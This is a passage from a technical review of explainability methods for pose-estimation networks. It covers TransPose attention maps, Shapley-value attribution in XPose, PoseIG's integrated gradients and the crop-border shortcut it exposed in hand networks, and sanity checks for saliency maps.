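Yang and colleagues' leading example is a person whose left ankle is behind a dog. According to their map, the network relies on the area around the ankle, the left upper leg and the joints of the right leg. More generally, they report that the network uses more parts of the body to find a hidden joint than a visible one, and that a hidden joint has less influence on the other predictions.

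For visible joints, the maps differed between versions of the network. The smaller of the two examined, with 6 million parameters, mostly used the area around the joint. The larger, with 17.3 million, also used distant joints, often the matching ones on the other side of the body. Yet on the two example pictures, both versions put the keypoints in exactly the same places, so a developer who saw only the output could not have told that they worked differently. If the maps are right, covering a distant limb should have much effect only on the larger version.

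The attention maps for both versions use the same threshold, 0.00075. The smaller version has 768 positions, so evenly spread attention would give each a weight of 0.0013, and its map includes some positions with below-average weight. The larger version has 3,072 positions and an even share of 0.0003, so its map includes only positions with above-average weight. The smaller version's areas therefore look more spread out than they would under an equally strict threshold. They still looked more local than the larger version's, so the difference is probably real.

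TransPose's explanations did not reduce its accuracy. The best TransPose model scored 75.8 on COCO's validation images, against 75.1 for a leading convolutional network with more than three times as many parameters. But the evidence for the maps is a few pictures that look reasonable. Yang and colleagues do not report the obvious test, which is to cover the right leg and check whether the predicted left ankle moves.

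### Do attention weights explain an output?

Natural language processing researchers had been arguing about whether attention explains predictions since the year before TransPose. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested models that classify text and answer questions, and found that mostly neither was true.

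For film reviews, Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention and by how strongly the output reacts to each word, then compared the two rankings. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, the agreement was about 0.37. In one negative review, the model's attention was concentrated on the word "waste", but they found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave almost the same prediction. Someone shown the second map would have been given a different and much less plausible explanation.

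The agreement rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that handles each word separately before taking the weighted average. In the main model, each word's description already included information from the words around it. TransPose resembles the main model in this respect because its positions exchange information several times before the last layer.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the finding about weak agreement but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model and changed them separately for each text, whereas the model had learned its weights together with its other parameters. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that people offer attention as one possible explanation, so finding another doesn't refute it.

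They also proposed tests, one of which is to force all the attention weights to be equal and retrain the model. On news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention hardly mattered there, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On hospital records for diabetes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

In another test, they gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.905 with weights from the original model. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions with different attention. The original weights were evidently higher on words that were useful in themselves. This result did not hold on hospital records for anaemia, where the alternative weights did as well as the original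 ones (0.932 and 0.931).

The dispute continues. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both positions rest mainly on experiments. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong, and isolate a part of the weights that they say causally affects the output. Their experiments are on language tasks too.

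The list of tests is most of what carries over to TransPose. The paper's closest experiment to these tests varied depth, and accuracy rose from 69.6 with two transformer layers to 72.6 with four. That suggests the layers are useful, but each contains other calculations besides attention. Retraining the model with equal attention weights in the last layer would be more informative. If accuracy stayed about the same, the dependency areas would explain very little.

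### Dividing the credit among keypoints

XPose requires no access to a network's internal workings. Qiu and colleagues cover the area around a keypoint, run the network again, and record how much the accuracy of each keypoint falls. They then calculate each keypoint's contribution using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the gains from cooperation among players in a game.

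Suppose the players are the left shoulder, elbow and wrist, and the payoff is how accurately a network locates the left elbow when only some of the three areas are visible. These numbers are invented:

| Visible areas | Accuracy for the elbow |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 10 |
| Shoulder | 34 |
| Elbow | 52 |
| Wrist | 22 |
| Shoulder and elbow | 64 |
| Shoulder and wrist | 52 |
| Elbow and wrist | 58 |
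| All three | 70 |

Covering one area at a time costs 12 points for the shoulder, 18 for the elbow and 6 for the wrist. That adds up to 36, but covering all three costs 60. The areas partly stand in for one another, so removing them singly understates what they do. The Shapley value deals with this by uncovering the areas in every possible order and averaging what each one adds:

| Order | Shoulder adds | Elbow adds | Wrist adds |
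|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder, elbow, wrist | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Shoulder, wrist, elbow | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Elbow, shoulder, wrist | 12 | 42 | 6 |
| Elbow, wrist, shoulder | 12 | 42 | 6 |
| Wrist, shoulder, elbow | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Wrist, elbow, shoulder | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| Average | 19 | 31 | 10 |

The averages add up to exactly 60. For K players the general formula, as *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) sets it out, is

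φ(X) = (1/K!) Σ [ν(X and the players before it) − ν(the players before it)],

where ν is the payoff and the sum runs over all K! orders. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives the usual argument for it. No other rule makes the shares add up to the total, gives nothing to a player that never adds anything, treats interchangeable players alike, and divides a sum of two games consistently. These properties guarantee a fair division of whatever payoff the researcher chose. They don't guarantee that the payoff was a good measure of what the network uses.

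### From 131,072 combinations to 96

Three players have eight possible combinations, while the 17 COCO keypoints have 2¹⁷, or 131,072. Evaluating every combination on the 5,000 validation images would take at least 655 million runs of the network. The 308 keypoints of Sapiens2 have 2³⁰⁸ combinations, a number with 93 digits.

Qiu and colleagues therefore sort the keypoints into five groups, with five keypoints for the head and three for each arm and leg. They calculate Shapley values among the keypoints within each group, then treat each group as a single player. That makes 32 combinations for the head, 8 for each limb and 32 for the five groups, or 96 in total. Another common way to reduce the computation is to sample some of the combinations at random, as *Shap-Mix* (2024), a paper on recognising actions from skeletons, notes. Sampling makes the values noisier. Grouping loses detail about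 how single keypoints in different groups affect each other, so XPose can give a value for the right leg's contribution to the left leg, but not for the right ankle's contribution to the left ankle.

The results look sensible. The left elbow gets 50.3 per cent of the credit for its own accuracy, the shoulder 25.3 and the wrist 24.4. The elbow also contributes more than the wrist to the shoulder's accuracy (18.6 per cent against 7.2). Qiu and colleagues point out that both this pattern and the five groups match human anatomy.

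The keypoint groups in XPose follow human anatomy partly because XPose builds anatomy into the grouping. Its score for grouping two keypoints adds the measured effect that covering one has on the other to a term for whether a limb connects them. The measurements before grouping are better evidence about the model because they don't include this term. Covering the left wrist lowers the left elbow's accuracy by 6.0 points and covering the left shoulder lowers it by 4.8, but covering the left knee lowers it by only 0.4.

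The same measurements also show a weakness of the method. The paper states that each keypoint's score falls most when its own area is covered, but its table shows that this is untrue of the eyes. Covering the left eye lowers that eye's score by 7.1 points, while covering the nose lowers it by 9.3. The network may use the nose to find the eyes, but a patch over the nose can easily cover part of an eye as well. Because a pose network receives pixels and not keypoints, XPose measures the contribution of the image patch around a keypoint, including whatever else is in the patch.

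This matters for the ankle behind the dog. XPose gives the right leg 16.1 per cent of the credit for the left leg, but Qiu and colleagues attribute the high figure to overlap, since a patch meant for one leg often covers the other. The figure therefore does not clearly confirm TransPose's map. When keypoints are covered individually, covering the right ankle lowers the left ankle's accuracy by 0.9 points, while covering the left knee lowers it by 2.1. These results are averages over many people, most of whose ankles are presumably not hidden in this way, so they cannot show what TransPose did in that picture. XPose's main results describe what usually affects the network's behaviour, whereas TransPose's map is about one image and depends on an untested interpretation of the network's internal workings.

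### Whether better accuracy confirms the explanation

Qiu and colleagues used their findings to design a training method called Group-based Keypoint Removal. For each group, with some probability, the software picks one keypoint and replaces a rectangle around it with random noise, leaving the rest of the group visible. The network then has to learn to infer, say, an elbow from the shoulder and wrist. They compared this with no covering and with random erasing, an older method that covers arbitrary rectangles. The scores are average precision, by the share of keypoints that were invisible:

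| Network | Training method | 0% hidden | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | No covering | 74.5 | 68.2 | 54.6 | 14.9 |
| HRNet | Random erasing | 74.9 | 68.5 | 55.0 | 15.3 |
| HRNet | Keypoint removal | 75.5 | 68.9 | 55.4 | 15.5 |
| HigherHRNet | No covering | 66.4 | 60.0 | 43.8 | 9.2 |
| HigherHRNet | Random erasing | 66.7 | 60.5 | 44.5 | 9.6 |
| HigherHRNet | Keypoint removal | 67.0 | 61.0 | 44.7 | 9.9 |
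| PolarPose | No covering | 68.5 | 62.1 | 47.3 | 10.3 |
| PolarPose | Random erasing | 68.9 | 62.7 | 47.7 | 10.6 |
| PolarPose | Keypoint removal | 69.3 | 63.3 | 47.9 | 11.0 |

The new method came first in all twelve comparisons, beating random erasing by 0.2 to 0.6 points. It probably helps a little, though the paper doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs. Whether it helps for the stated reason is less clear. If the networks had learned to infer hidden joints, we would expect the largest gains where more joints are hidden. But HRNet gained 1.0 point over no covering on images with nothing hidden, and 0.6 on those with 75 per cent hidden. The other two networks gained most at 25 per cent.

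The gain is even weaker evidence for the Shapley values, because the training method doesn't use them, only the five groups, which anyone could have written down by looking at a skeleton. A better experiment would replace the groups with arbitrary ones, or cover the same number of keypoints without regard to groups. If accuracy rose just as much, the explanation would have added nothing. Qiu and colleagues claim only that explainable AI can directly improve pose estimators, which may well be true in the sense that it led them to the method. But a fix can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong, as with the crossed legs and the shoes, so the improvement isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful.

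### Later work on pose and other linked outputs

Pose researchers still use both kinds of explanation. *Beyond Static Frames* (2026) extends attention maps to video, with a separate map for each joint over the current frame and two neighbouring ones. It presents the maps as validation that each joint's attention falls on the right region and ignores the rest. The maps are useful for checking a design, but the doubts about TransPose apply to them too, because attention can fall on the right region without determining the model's answer.

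*CIGPose* (2026) builds connections between keypoints into the network. In its example, a left ankle is hidden and in shadow, the network's estimate is spread over many positions, and a later stage infers the ankle's position from visible keypoints such as the left knee. The paper's tests on COCO images support part of this account, since the keypoints that the network marked as uncertain had larger errors than others on the same person. The part about the knee mainly describes how the network is designed to let information pass between keypoints. To learn how much the ankle estimate depends on the knee, one would have to cut the connection between them.

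Shapley values are also used to divide credit among sensors in networks that combine several of them, as in *Towards Balanced Multi-Modal Learning in 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2025). The paper warns that a payoff based on the size of the error may misstate how informative each sensor is. With radar or WiFi, the predicted pose hardly changed from one input to the next. A network that always predicts an average pose can have a moderate error without having learned anything from its sensor. XPose's payoff also measures accuracy, so it is open to a similar objection.

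The number of outputs is a problem for all these methods. Semov (2025), in *Adapting Explainable AI methods for multi-target tasks*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft on telling two cricket shots apart, names the dependencies between keypoints as a main obstacle. Most explanation methods were designed to explain a single number, such as the score for "cat". A pose has at least 34, an x and a y for each of 17 keypoints. Adding them up produces a single number but can hide the effect being studied. If a patch of sleeve moves the predicted wrist 10 pixels right and 10 pixels up, x rises by 10 and y falls by 10, so their sum stays the same.

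Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, proved a version of this for networks that predict directions, showing that any fixed single-number summary has blind points, where it fails to register small changes in the direction. They also ran a deletion test on the predicted rotation of objects in photographs, measuring how far the prediction turned as they removed more of the top-ranked pixels. The prediction turned by an average of 48.9 degrees with a ranking based on the sum of the outputs and 63.0 degrees with one that kept the outputs separate, so the second ranking was better at identifying the pixels that mattered to the prediction.

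Their results elsewhere were mixed. For one network that predicts where people are looking, their basic map did worse at every share of deleted pixels than a much simpler method, which covers one patch of the photograph at a time and records how far the predicted gaze moves.

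## PoseIG: how pixel attribution exposed a shortcut in hand pose estimation

XPose covers only the areas around keypoints, so it cannot reveal that a network relies on something outside the body, such as the edge of the picture. In *Analyzing and Diagnosing Pose Estimation with Attributions*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed PoseIG, which attributes a share of each keypoint prediction to every pixel. Applying it to networks that find hand joints led them to a fault in how most researchers prepared their training images.

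### Integrated gradients

PoseIG adapts integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). A plain gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in one pixel, which can mislead when the output has levelled off. Their example is a function f that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though f would be 0 if x were 0.

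Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, which stands for the absence of information and is often a black image. The software moves from the baseline to the input in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, and averages. The credit for pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where x is the image, x′ the baseline, F the output, and α the position along the path. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5, and the credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. That is exactly how much f changed. The credits always add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline, a property called completeness.

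Like integrated gradients, the Shapley value divides a total exactly, but the two methods can give different answers. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is smaller along the whole path. The Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

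"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies its method, integrated gradients, with mathematical requirements because its authors could not think of an experiment that would reliably tell a faulty attribution method from a faulty network. If the attribution map for a hand joint is bright in the background, the network may be using the background, or the map may be wrong.

### Starting from a blurred photograph

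With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no credit, however the network uses it. He et al. showed this by filling in a person's outline with solid black and then with solid white. Each baseline gave little or no credit to pixels of its own colour and more to pixels of the opposite colour.

They therefore chose a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline, with a path that gradually sharpens it. Gu and Dong (2020), in *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, had done the same for networks that enlarge low-resolution images. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) also argue for blurring in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, because it only removes detail, whereas a baseline of random noise can create shapes that were never in the picture. In one of their examples, a network had correctly classified a container as eggnog, and only the blur-based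 map marked the packaging label. The network classified similar containers without that label as water jugs, so the label probably mattered.

A blurred baseline has biases too. A pixel in the middle of a large plain area hardly changes when the picture is blurred, so it gets little credit. He and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that outlines and edges are important for pose estimation. Even if they are, a particular network may rely on something else, and the map is supposed to show what it relies on. Their blur, with a standard deviation of 19 pixels, also leaves coarse shapes in place. If the network can locate a joint from those shapes alone, they will get no credit on the map.

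The formula printed in He and colleagues is also correct only for a straight path, because it multiplies the accumulated gradient by the total difference between the sharp and the blurred pixel. On any other path, the gradient at each step has to be multiplied by the pixel's change in that step, as it is in Gu and Dong and in Xu and colleagues. Under the printed formula, a pixel that brightened and then darkened again to its starting value would get no credit. If the software follows that formula, the maps lose completeness, one of the guarantees that made integrated gradients attractive, though they may still be good enough for comparing networks.

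### Turning a position into a score

A pose network has no single score for an attribution method to divide up, so He and colleagues give each joint one that depends on its distance d from the labelled position:

S = exp(−0.3d²).

| Distance d | Score | Gain in score per unit if d shrinks slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.002 |

Developers need the correct answer to compute this score, so PoseIG works only on labelled images. They can use it on their test set but not on a photograph a customer has just sent. It would not have helped with the Kinect's figure on the rubbish bag either, because a bag has no correct head position.

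PoseIG also addresses a slightly different question from the colleague's. The colleague wanted to know why the network chose that particular wrong place for the man with crossed legs, whereas PoseIG credits pixels for their effect on how close the prediction came to the right place. Someone could use the predicted position in the formula instead of the labelled one, but He and colleagues do not report trying this.

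When the error is large, the score is close to zero, so there is almost nothing to divide among the pixels. The indices described below rescale every map first, so a map that divides a score of 0.0006 counts as much as one that divides 0.74. How serious this is depends on the unit of d, which the paper does not give. An error of 10 pixels scores about 10⁻¹³ if d is in pixels, but 0.15 if d is in grid cells four pixels wide. Ordinary integrated gradients has a related weakness. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) that the parts of the path where the output barely changes contribute a disproportionate share of the final attribution.

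The score needs coordinates, and many networks produce heatmaps. Taking the highest cell gives coordinates but no useful gradient, because a tiny change to one pixel normally leaves the same cell highest. He and colleagues replace this step with soft-argmax, a weighted average of all positions:

Ĵ = Σₚ p·exp(βhₚ) / Σₚ exp(βhₚ),

where hₚ is the heatmap's score at position p and β controls how far the highest scores dominate. In the invented heatmap for the left knee, the highest cell is centred 50 pixels from the left edge. With β = 100, soft-argmax also gives 50. With β = 10 it gives 102, a point between the man's knees, because the cell with 0.41 still has a lot of weight. PoseIG can therefore end up explaining a somewhat different output from the one that the program reports.

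He and colleagues found that changing the form of the output or the constant in the score changed the maps for a single network. They kept both the same when comparing networks, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show which map is right.

### Three numbers for each map

To compare many maps, He and colleagues summarise each one in three indices. In the formulas, N is the number of pixels and gᵢ is pixel i's share of the credit.

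The foreground index measures how much of the credit falls on the body or hand:

FI = N × Σ gᵢmᵢ / Σ mᵢ,

where mᵢ is 1 for pixels on the body or hand (with a margin of 5 pixels) and 0 elsewhere. This is the average credit of a foreground pixel divided by the average credit of any pixel. If a hand fills 40 per cent of the picture and gets 70 per cent of the credit, FI is 70/40 = 1.75. Credit spread evenly over the picture gives 1. The highest possible value for this hand is 2.5, but a smaller hand could score higher.

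The locality index makes the same comparison for a small spot around a joint:

LI = N × Σ gᵢhᵢ / Σ hᵢ, with hᵢ = exp(−rᵢ²/8),

where rᵢ is the pixel's distance from the joint's true position. The weight hᵢ is 0.61 at 2 pixels and only 0.01 at 6. The average LI was 7.18 for a body pose network called HRNet and 6.67 for an older one, Simple Baseline. Pixels right next to a joint therefore got about seven times the average credit.

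The diffusion index, which He and colleagues took from Gu and Dong, measures how evenly the credit is spread:

DI = 100 × (1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |gᵢ − gⱼ| / (2N²ḡ)),

where ḡ is the average credit. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. In a picture of four pixels, equal credit gives a DI of 100, shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 75, and a single pixel with all the credit gives 25. He and colleagues describe DI as a measure of spatial range, but the formula ignores where the pixels are. Two bright pixels count the same whether they are neighbours or in opposite corners.

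### Checking the maps and choosing the images

He and colleagues tested whether the maps were faithful by altering each pixel in proportion to its credit and measuring how much the joint's error changed. For comparison, they did the same with a random map whose values came from the original. Fading pixels towards the image's average colour changed the error 1.57 to 1.76 times as much with the real map as with the random one, depending on the joint. Fading them towards random noise changed it 2.01 to 5.17 times as much. They also checked that the maps changed when they randomised the network's parameters.

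The maps clearly contain some information about what the network uses. But randomly scattered credit is a weak comparison, and a disc drawn around the joint would probably have beaten it too. These tests also used a different kind of network from the knuckle experiments. They used Simple Baseline, which produces heatmaps for bodies, while the knuckle experiments used a network that predicts the coordinates of hand joints directly.

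In body pose networks, PoseIG spread the credit for hidden joints more widely than for visible ones, as Yang and colleagues' attention maps for TransPose had suggested. TransPose also had a higher DI than the convolutional heatmap networks, which fits the idea that it uses distant parts of the body, although DI alone does not show which parts. It was more accurate than HRNet on easy images (average error 1.88 against 2.13) but less accurate on hard ones (9.47 against 8.59). He and colleagues suspect that it sometimes picks a similar joint elsewhere on the body.

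He and colleagues calculated the indices on only 300 test images from each dataset, the ones with "the greatest performance difference". Gu and Dong had also been selective, picking 150 images out of more than 30,000 that were hard and on which their networks differed, because easy images reveal little about what limits a network. Selecting images this way is sensible for finding differences between networks, but the averages then describe unusual images and may exaggerate the differences. He and colleagues could have added 300 randomly chosen images to show what was typical.

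### The joints that looked too easy

He and colleagues noticed that networks for two-dimensional hand poses located the knuckles (the MCP joints, where the fingers meet the palm) more accurately than any other joint. Yet the knuckles also had the lowest foreground index and the highest diffusion index, so the networks seemed to rely least on the hand's pixels for the joints they located best.

He and colleagues then counted suspicious cases, in which both the error and the foreground index were in the lowest quarter over all joints. If the two were unrelated, 6.25 per cent of cases would qualify. In a network that predicts coordinates directly, the rate was 7.44 per cent for knuckles and 2.7 per cent for other joints. For the middle finger's knuckle, it was 16.25 per cent. In the map for one such case, most of the credit was on the background.

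They suspected the way the training images had been prepared. Most projects first cut out a square around the hand and then shift, rotate or resize that square to create more variety. When the software shifts the square, it fills the empty strip at the edge with black. Suppose the square is 200 pixels wide and the middle knuckle is usually at the centre, pixel 100. A shift of 20 pixels to the right leaves a black strip 20 pixels wide on the left and moves the knuckle to 120. A network could learn to locate the knuckle by adding the width of the strip to 100, without using the pixels that show the hand. Less commonly, projects shift the whole photograph first and then crop it, so the edges contain real background, which doesn't reveal the shift.

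To test the idea, He and colleagues built a second test set in which they varied the centre and scale of the crops. They then trained the network in three ways. The baseline cropped first and shifted the result by up to 20 pixels. Another version did the same but also moved the centre of the crop by up to 20 pixels, which they call crop noise. The remaining version cropped last. These are the average errors, for which the paper gives no unit:

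| Training | Knuckles, ordinary test | Knuckles, altered crops | Other joints, ordinary test | Other joints, altered crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.46 | 43.89 | 15.23 | 41.04 |
| Cropping last | 12.56 | 12.87 | 16.49 | 17.27 |
| Crop noise | 12.30 | 11.68 | 14.93 | 15.14 |

On the altered crops, the baseline's knuckle error more than tripled, while the two retrained networks were hardly affected. The share of suspicious cases for the middle knuckle fell from 16.25 per cent to 10.00 per cent when cropping was done last, and to 6.56 per cent with crop noise. From these results, He and colleagues concluded that the baseline had learned a shortcut from the combination of black borders and nearly constant crop centres.

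### What retraining established

The experiment provides good evidence that the baseline network depended on how its images had been cropped. Its training images had included hands shifted off centre, so a lack of variety in position cannot be the whole explanation. But every shifted hand in those images came with a matching black border. Cropping last removed the borders and prevented the collapse. Crop noise also prevented it, although the images still had borders, presumably because a border no longer revealed where the hand was. Both results fit He and colleagues' explanation. However, the altered test set also varied the scale of the crops, and the paper doesn't report how much that contributed to the collapse.

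The evidence that the shortcut was specific to knuckles is much weaker. When the crop changed, the error for the other joints also rose, from 15.23 to 41.04. That increase of 25.81 is about four fifths of the knuckles' increase of 31.43. The knuckles' larger increase may reflect their position nearest the centre of the crop, where a rule based on borders would work best. But the main result is that the network became much less accurate across the whole hand.

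He and colleagues also call the knuckles' accuracy artificially high. If the shortcut had caused that accuracy, removing it should have made the knuckles less accurate on ordinary test images. But their error barely changed, from 12.46 to 12.56 with cropping last and 12.30 with crop noise, and they were still more accurate than the other joints. Cropping last raised the other joints' error more, from 15.23 to 16.49. Perhaps knuckles are easier to find because the palm bends less than the fingers.

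The original clue was also small. Before retraining, the average foreground index was 1.75 for knuckles and 1.81 for the other joints. If the hand filled 40 per cent of the picture, it would receive 70.0 per cent of the credit for knuckles and 72.4 per cent for the other joints. After retraining, the order reversed, as the explanation predicts, but the differences were still slight. Knuckles scored 1.80 and the other joints 1.77 with cropping last, and 1.85 and 1.77 with crop noise. The index is also hard to compare between test sets. On the altered crops, where the baseline network failed, its index for knuckles rose to 2.28. Looser crops that left the hand smaller in the picture would produce such a rise, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

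The maps led He and colleagues to look at the background, and one picture made them think of the borders. They confirmed the fault by changing the crops and retraining. Any developer could have tested the network on shifted crops without computing gradients, but most projects had kept the default order of steps. The maps were therefore useful even if they were not entirely faithful.

Their explanation is based on the system's design and supported by a behavioural test, but it does not describe what the network computes from a black strip. He and colleagues do not report a direct test of the suspected rule, which would be to paint a black strip 20 pixels wide on the left of an ordinary test image and leave the hand where it is. If the predicted knuckle moved about 20 pixels to the right, the network would be using the strip roughly as suspected. If only the fingertips moved, the explanation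 about knuckles would be wrong.

For anyone using the network, the overall collapse in accuracy matters more than the particular effect on the knuckles. In a finished product, another program must find the hand and draw a box around it, and it will not centre every box as neatly as the benchmark does. The ordinary test score did not reveal this weakness because the test images had been cropped in the same regular way as the training images.

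### Joints predicted in another joint's place

The other fault that He and colleagues investigated is inversion, the one in the crossed-legs example. They count an inversion when a predicted joint lies within 5 pixels of a different joint's true position and more than 5 pixels from its own. About 16.7 per cent of the keypoints that Simple Baseline misplaced by more than 10 pixels were inversions.

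They call this error under-explored, which is only partly fair because Ronchi and Perona had counted inversions in 2017. They estimated that correcting inversions would raise average precision by about 4 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for correcting joints predicted nowhere near any body part. *Rethinking Keypoint Representations* (2021) had used their analysis to compare several newer networks. But Ronchi and Perona counted only confusions between left and right. He and colleagues also counted confusions along a limb, such as an ankle predicted at the knee of the same leg, and found that these were more common.

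| Type of inversion | Example | Frequency | Change after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | Left wrist at right wrist | 21.2% | +12.2% |
| Outer joint at inner joint | Left ankle at left knee | 28.7% | −68.6% |
| Inner joint at outer joint | Right elbow at right wrist | 10.7% | −49.5% |
| Other | | 3.4% | −38.2% |

The frequencies add up to 64 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain what they are percentages of. If they share the same base, the repair reduced the total number of inversions by about 37 per cent.

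The maps showed that inversions tended to occur when the area around the wrong joint received a lot of credit. This is unsurprising, since a network that places an ankle on a knee has presumably responded to something near the knee. It leaves open why the network mistook that for an ankle. Inversions are also large errors, for which the score may leave very little credit to divide among the pixels.

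He and colleagues repaired the network by adding a smaller one that takes the heatmaps for all 17 joints and passes information between joints that are connected in the body. They trained only this addition and left the original network unchanged. Cases of the left ankle predicted at the left knee fell from 101 to 14. They report no overall accuracy for the repaired network, so readers cannot tell whether this improvement outweighed the additional confusions between left and right.

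The result may be uneven because the connections make it easy to detect a shin of no length, which a skeleton has when its ankle is placed on its own knee. Swapping the legs leaves the shins and thighs at normal length. He and colleagues instead suggest that the repaired network relies more on the matching joint on the other side. Their evidence is weak, because the locality index rose only from 4.26 to 4.30. A developer who had seen only the total would not have known that the repair made the left-right error worse.

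### How new PoseIG was, and what came after

Researchers had tried to interpret pose networks before PoseIG, so He and colleagues' description of it as the first interpretability technique designed for pose estimation is too broad. Their own comparison of networks included TransPose, whose makers offered its attention maps as explanations. *Heterogeneous Multi-task Learning for Human Pose Estimation with Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) had examined the inside of a body pose network and found units that responded mostly to heads, shoulders or arms. *PoseNet* (2015) showed which pixels mattered to a network that works out where a camera is. It used the gradient of the training error, so its maps also required the correct answer. Its developers were surprised that the network was sensitive to large plain areas such as road, grass and sky.

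The closest predecessor is *PARE* (2021). Its developers slid a grey square, 40 pixels wide, across photographs of people and recorded how the error of each joint in the predicted three-dimensional pose changed. Covering the background had little effect. When a person's ankles were hidden, covering the thigh made the predicted ankles worse, and covering the pelvis could even disturb the head. They repeated the test over a whole dataset and used the results to design a network that coped better with hidden limbs. The resulting maps are coarser than PoseIG's, but they require no gradients or path, and they show how the prediction changes when part of the picture is missing. The same test on a hand network would also have covered the black borders, and might have led to the same suspicion.

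He and colleagues' introduction makes a narrower claim, that PoseIG is the first method for pixel-level attribution maps designed specifically for pose estimation. This is easier to defend if "pose" means the joints of a body or hand. The indices and the common score for different kinds of network were also a real addition. Work on objects was moving in the same direction, and *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation* (Govi, 2023) used pixel attribution to study how the background misleads networks that estimate an object's position and orientation.

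No one seems to have published a replication of the knuckle experiment. Semov describes PoseIG as particularly helpful for identifying failures such as misplaced joints, but for his cricket shots he compared the heatmaps of different joints instead. Researchers are still developing the underlying method, including coarse-to-fine versions such as the one in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

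## Experiments with planted faults and studies of working developers

He and colleagues found the fault in their hand pose network with an attribution method they had designed themselves. It is less clear whether an ordinary developer could do the same with an existing method. Some researchers test this by planting a fault in a vision model, so they know what an explanation should show. Others watch or interview people who build such models for a living.

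A developer might want an explanation to confirm a fault they already suspect, to discover one they don't, or to decide whether a model is ready for use. An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. Suppose a network classifies X-rays using the hospital's printed tag. A developer who suspects this can check whether the attribution map is bright at the tag, but one who doesn't suspect it and examines only X-rays without tags will see no sign of the fault.

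### Scrambling the parameters

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test of whether an attribution map, also called a saliency map, depends on the model at all. The test replaces the network's parameters, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. If the map stays the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

In the toy model f = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient is 3 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. If random weights turn the model into f = −x₁ + 2x₂, the gradient becomes −1 and 2. It passes the test because it changed with the weights.

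Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on several networks, including Inception v3, which classifies photographs. They randomised the layer nearest the output, then worked down towards the pixels, comparing the map at each stage with the original. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, failed the test because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and GradCAM, also failed.

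Maps from guided backpropagation also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard operation that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network or training data. An edge detector would draw the same outline of a bird for any answer, so a neat outline can look like a good explanation for the answer "bird" without explaining it.

Integrated gradients, the method that PoseIG adapts, had mixed results. Its map for a photograph of a small bird still showed the bird's shape after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. When they kept the sign of each pixel's value, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately, but it stayed high when they ignored the sign. Black pixels get no credit when the baseline is black, so the map of a white digit on a black background will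 always be shaped like the digit, whatever the parameters.

In another test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised them, matching the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as important. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could also mistake the integrated gradients of such a network for legitimate ones.

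*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's results depend on the task and the images. In its experiments, each picture contained more than one object, and only one of them set the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed the test on these pictures, marking the object that determined the label and giving a different map for a random network. One likely reason for the earlier failure is that almost any map will highlight the object in a picture that has only one. Guided backpropagation may therefore be more useful than it first appeared, but a developer whose pictures each show one object still has reason to avoid it.

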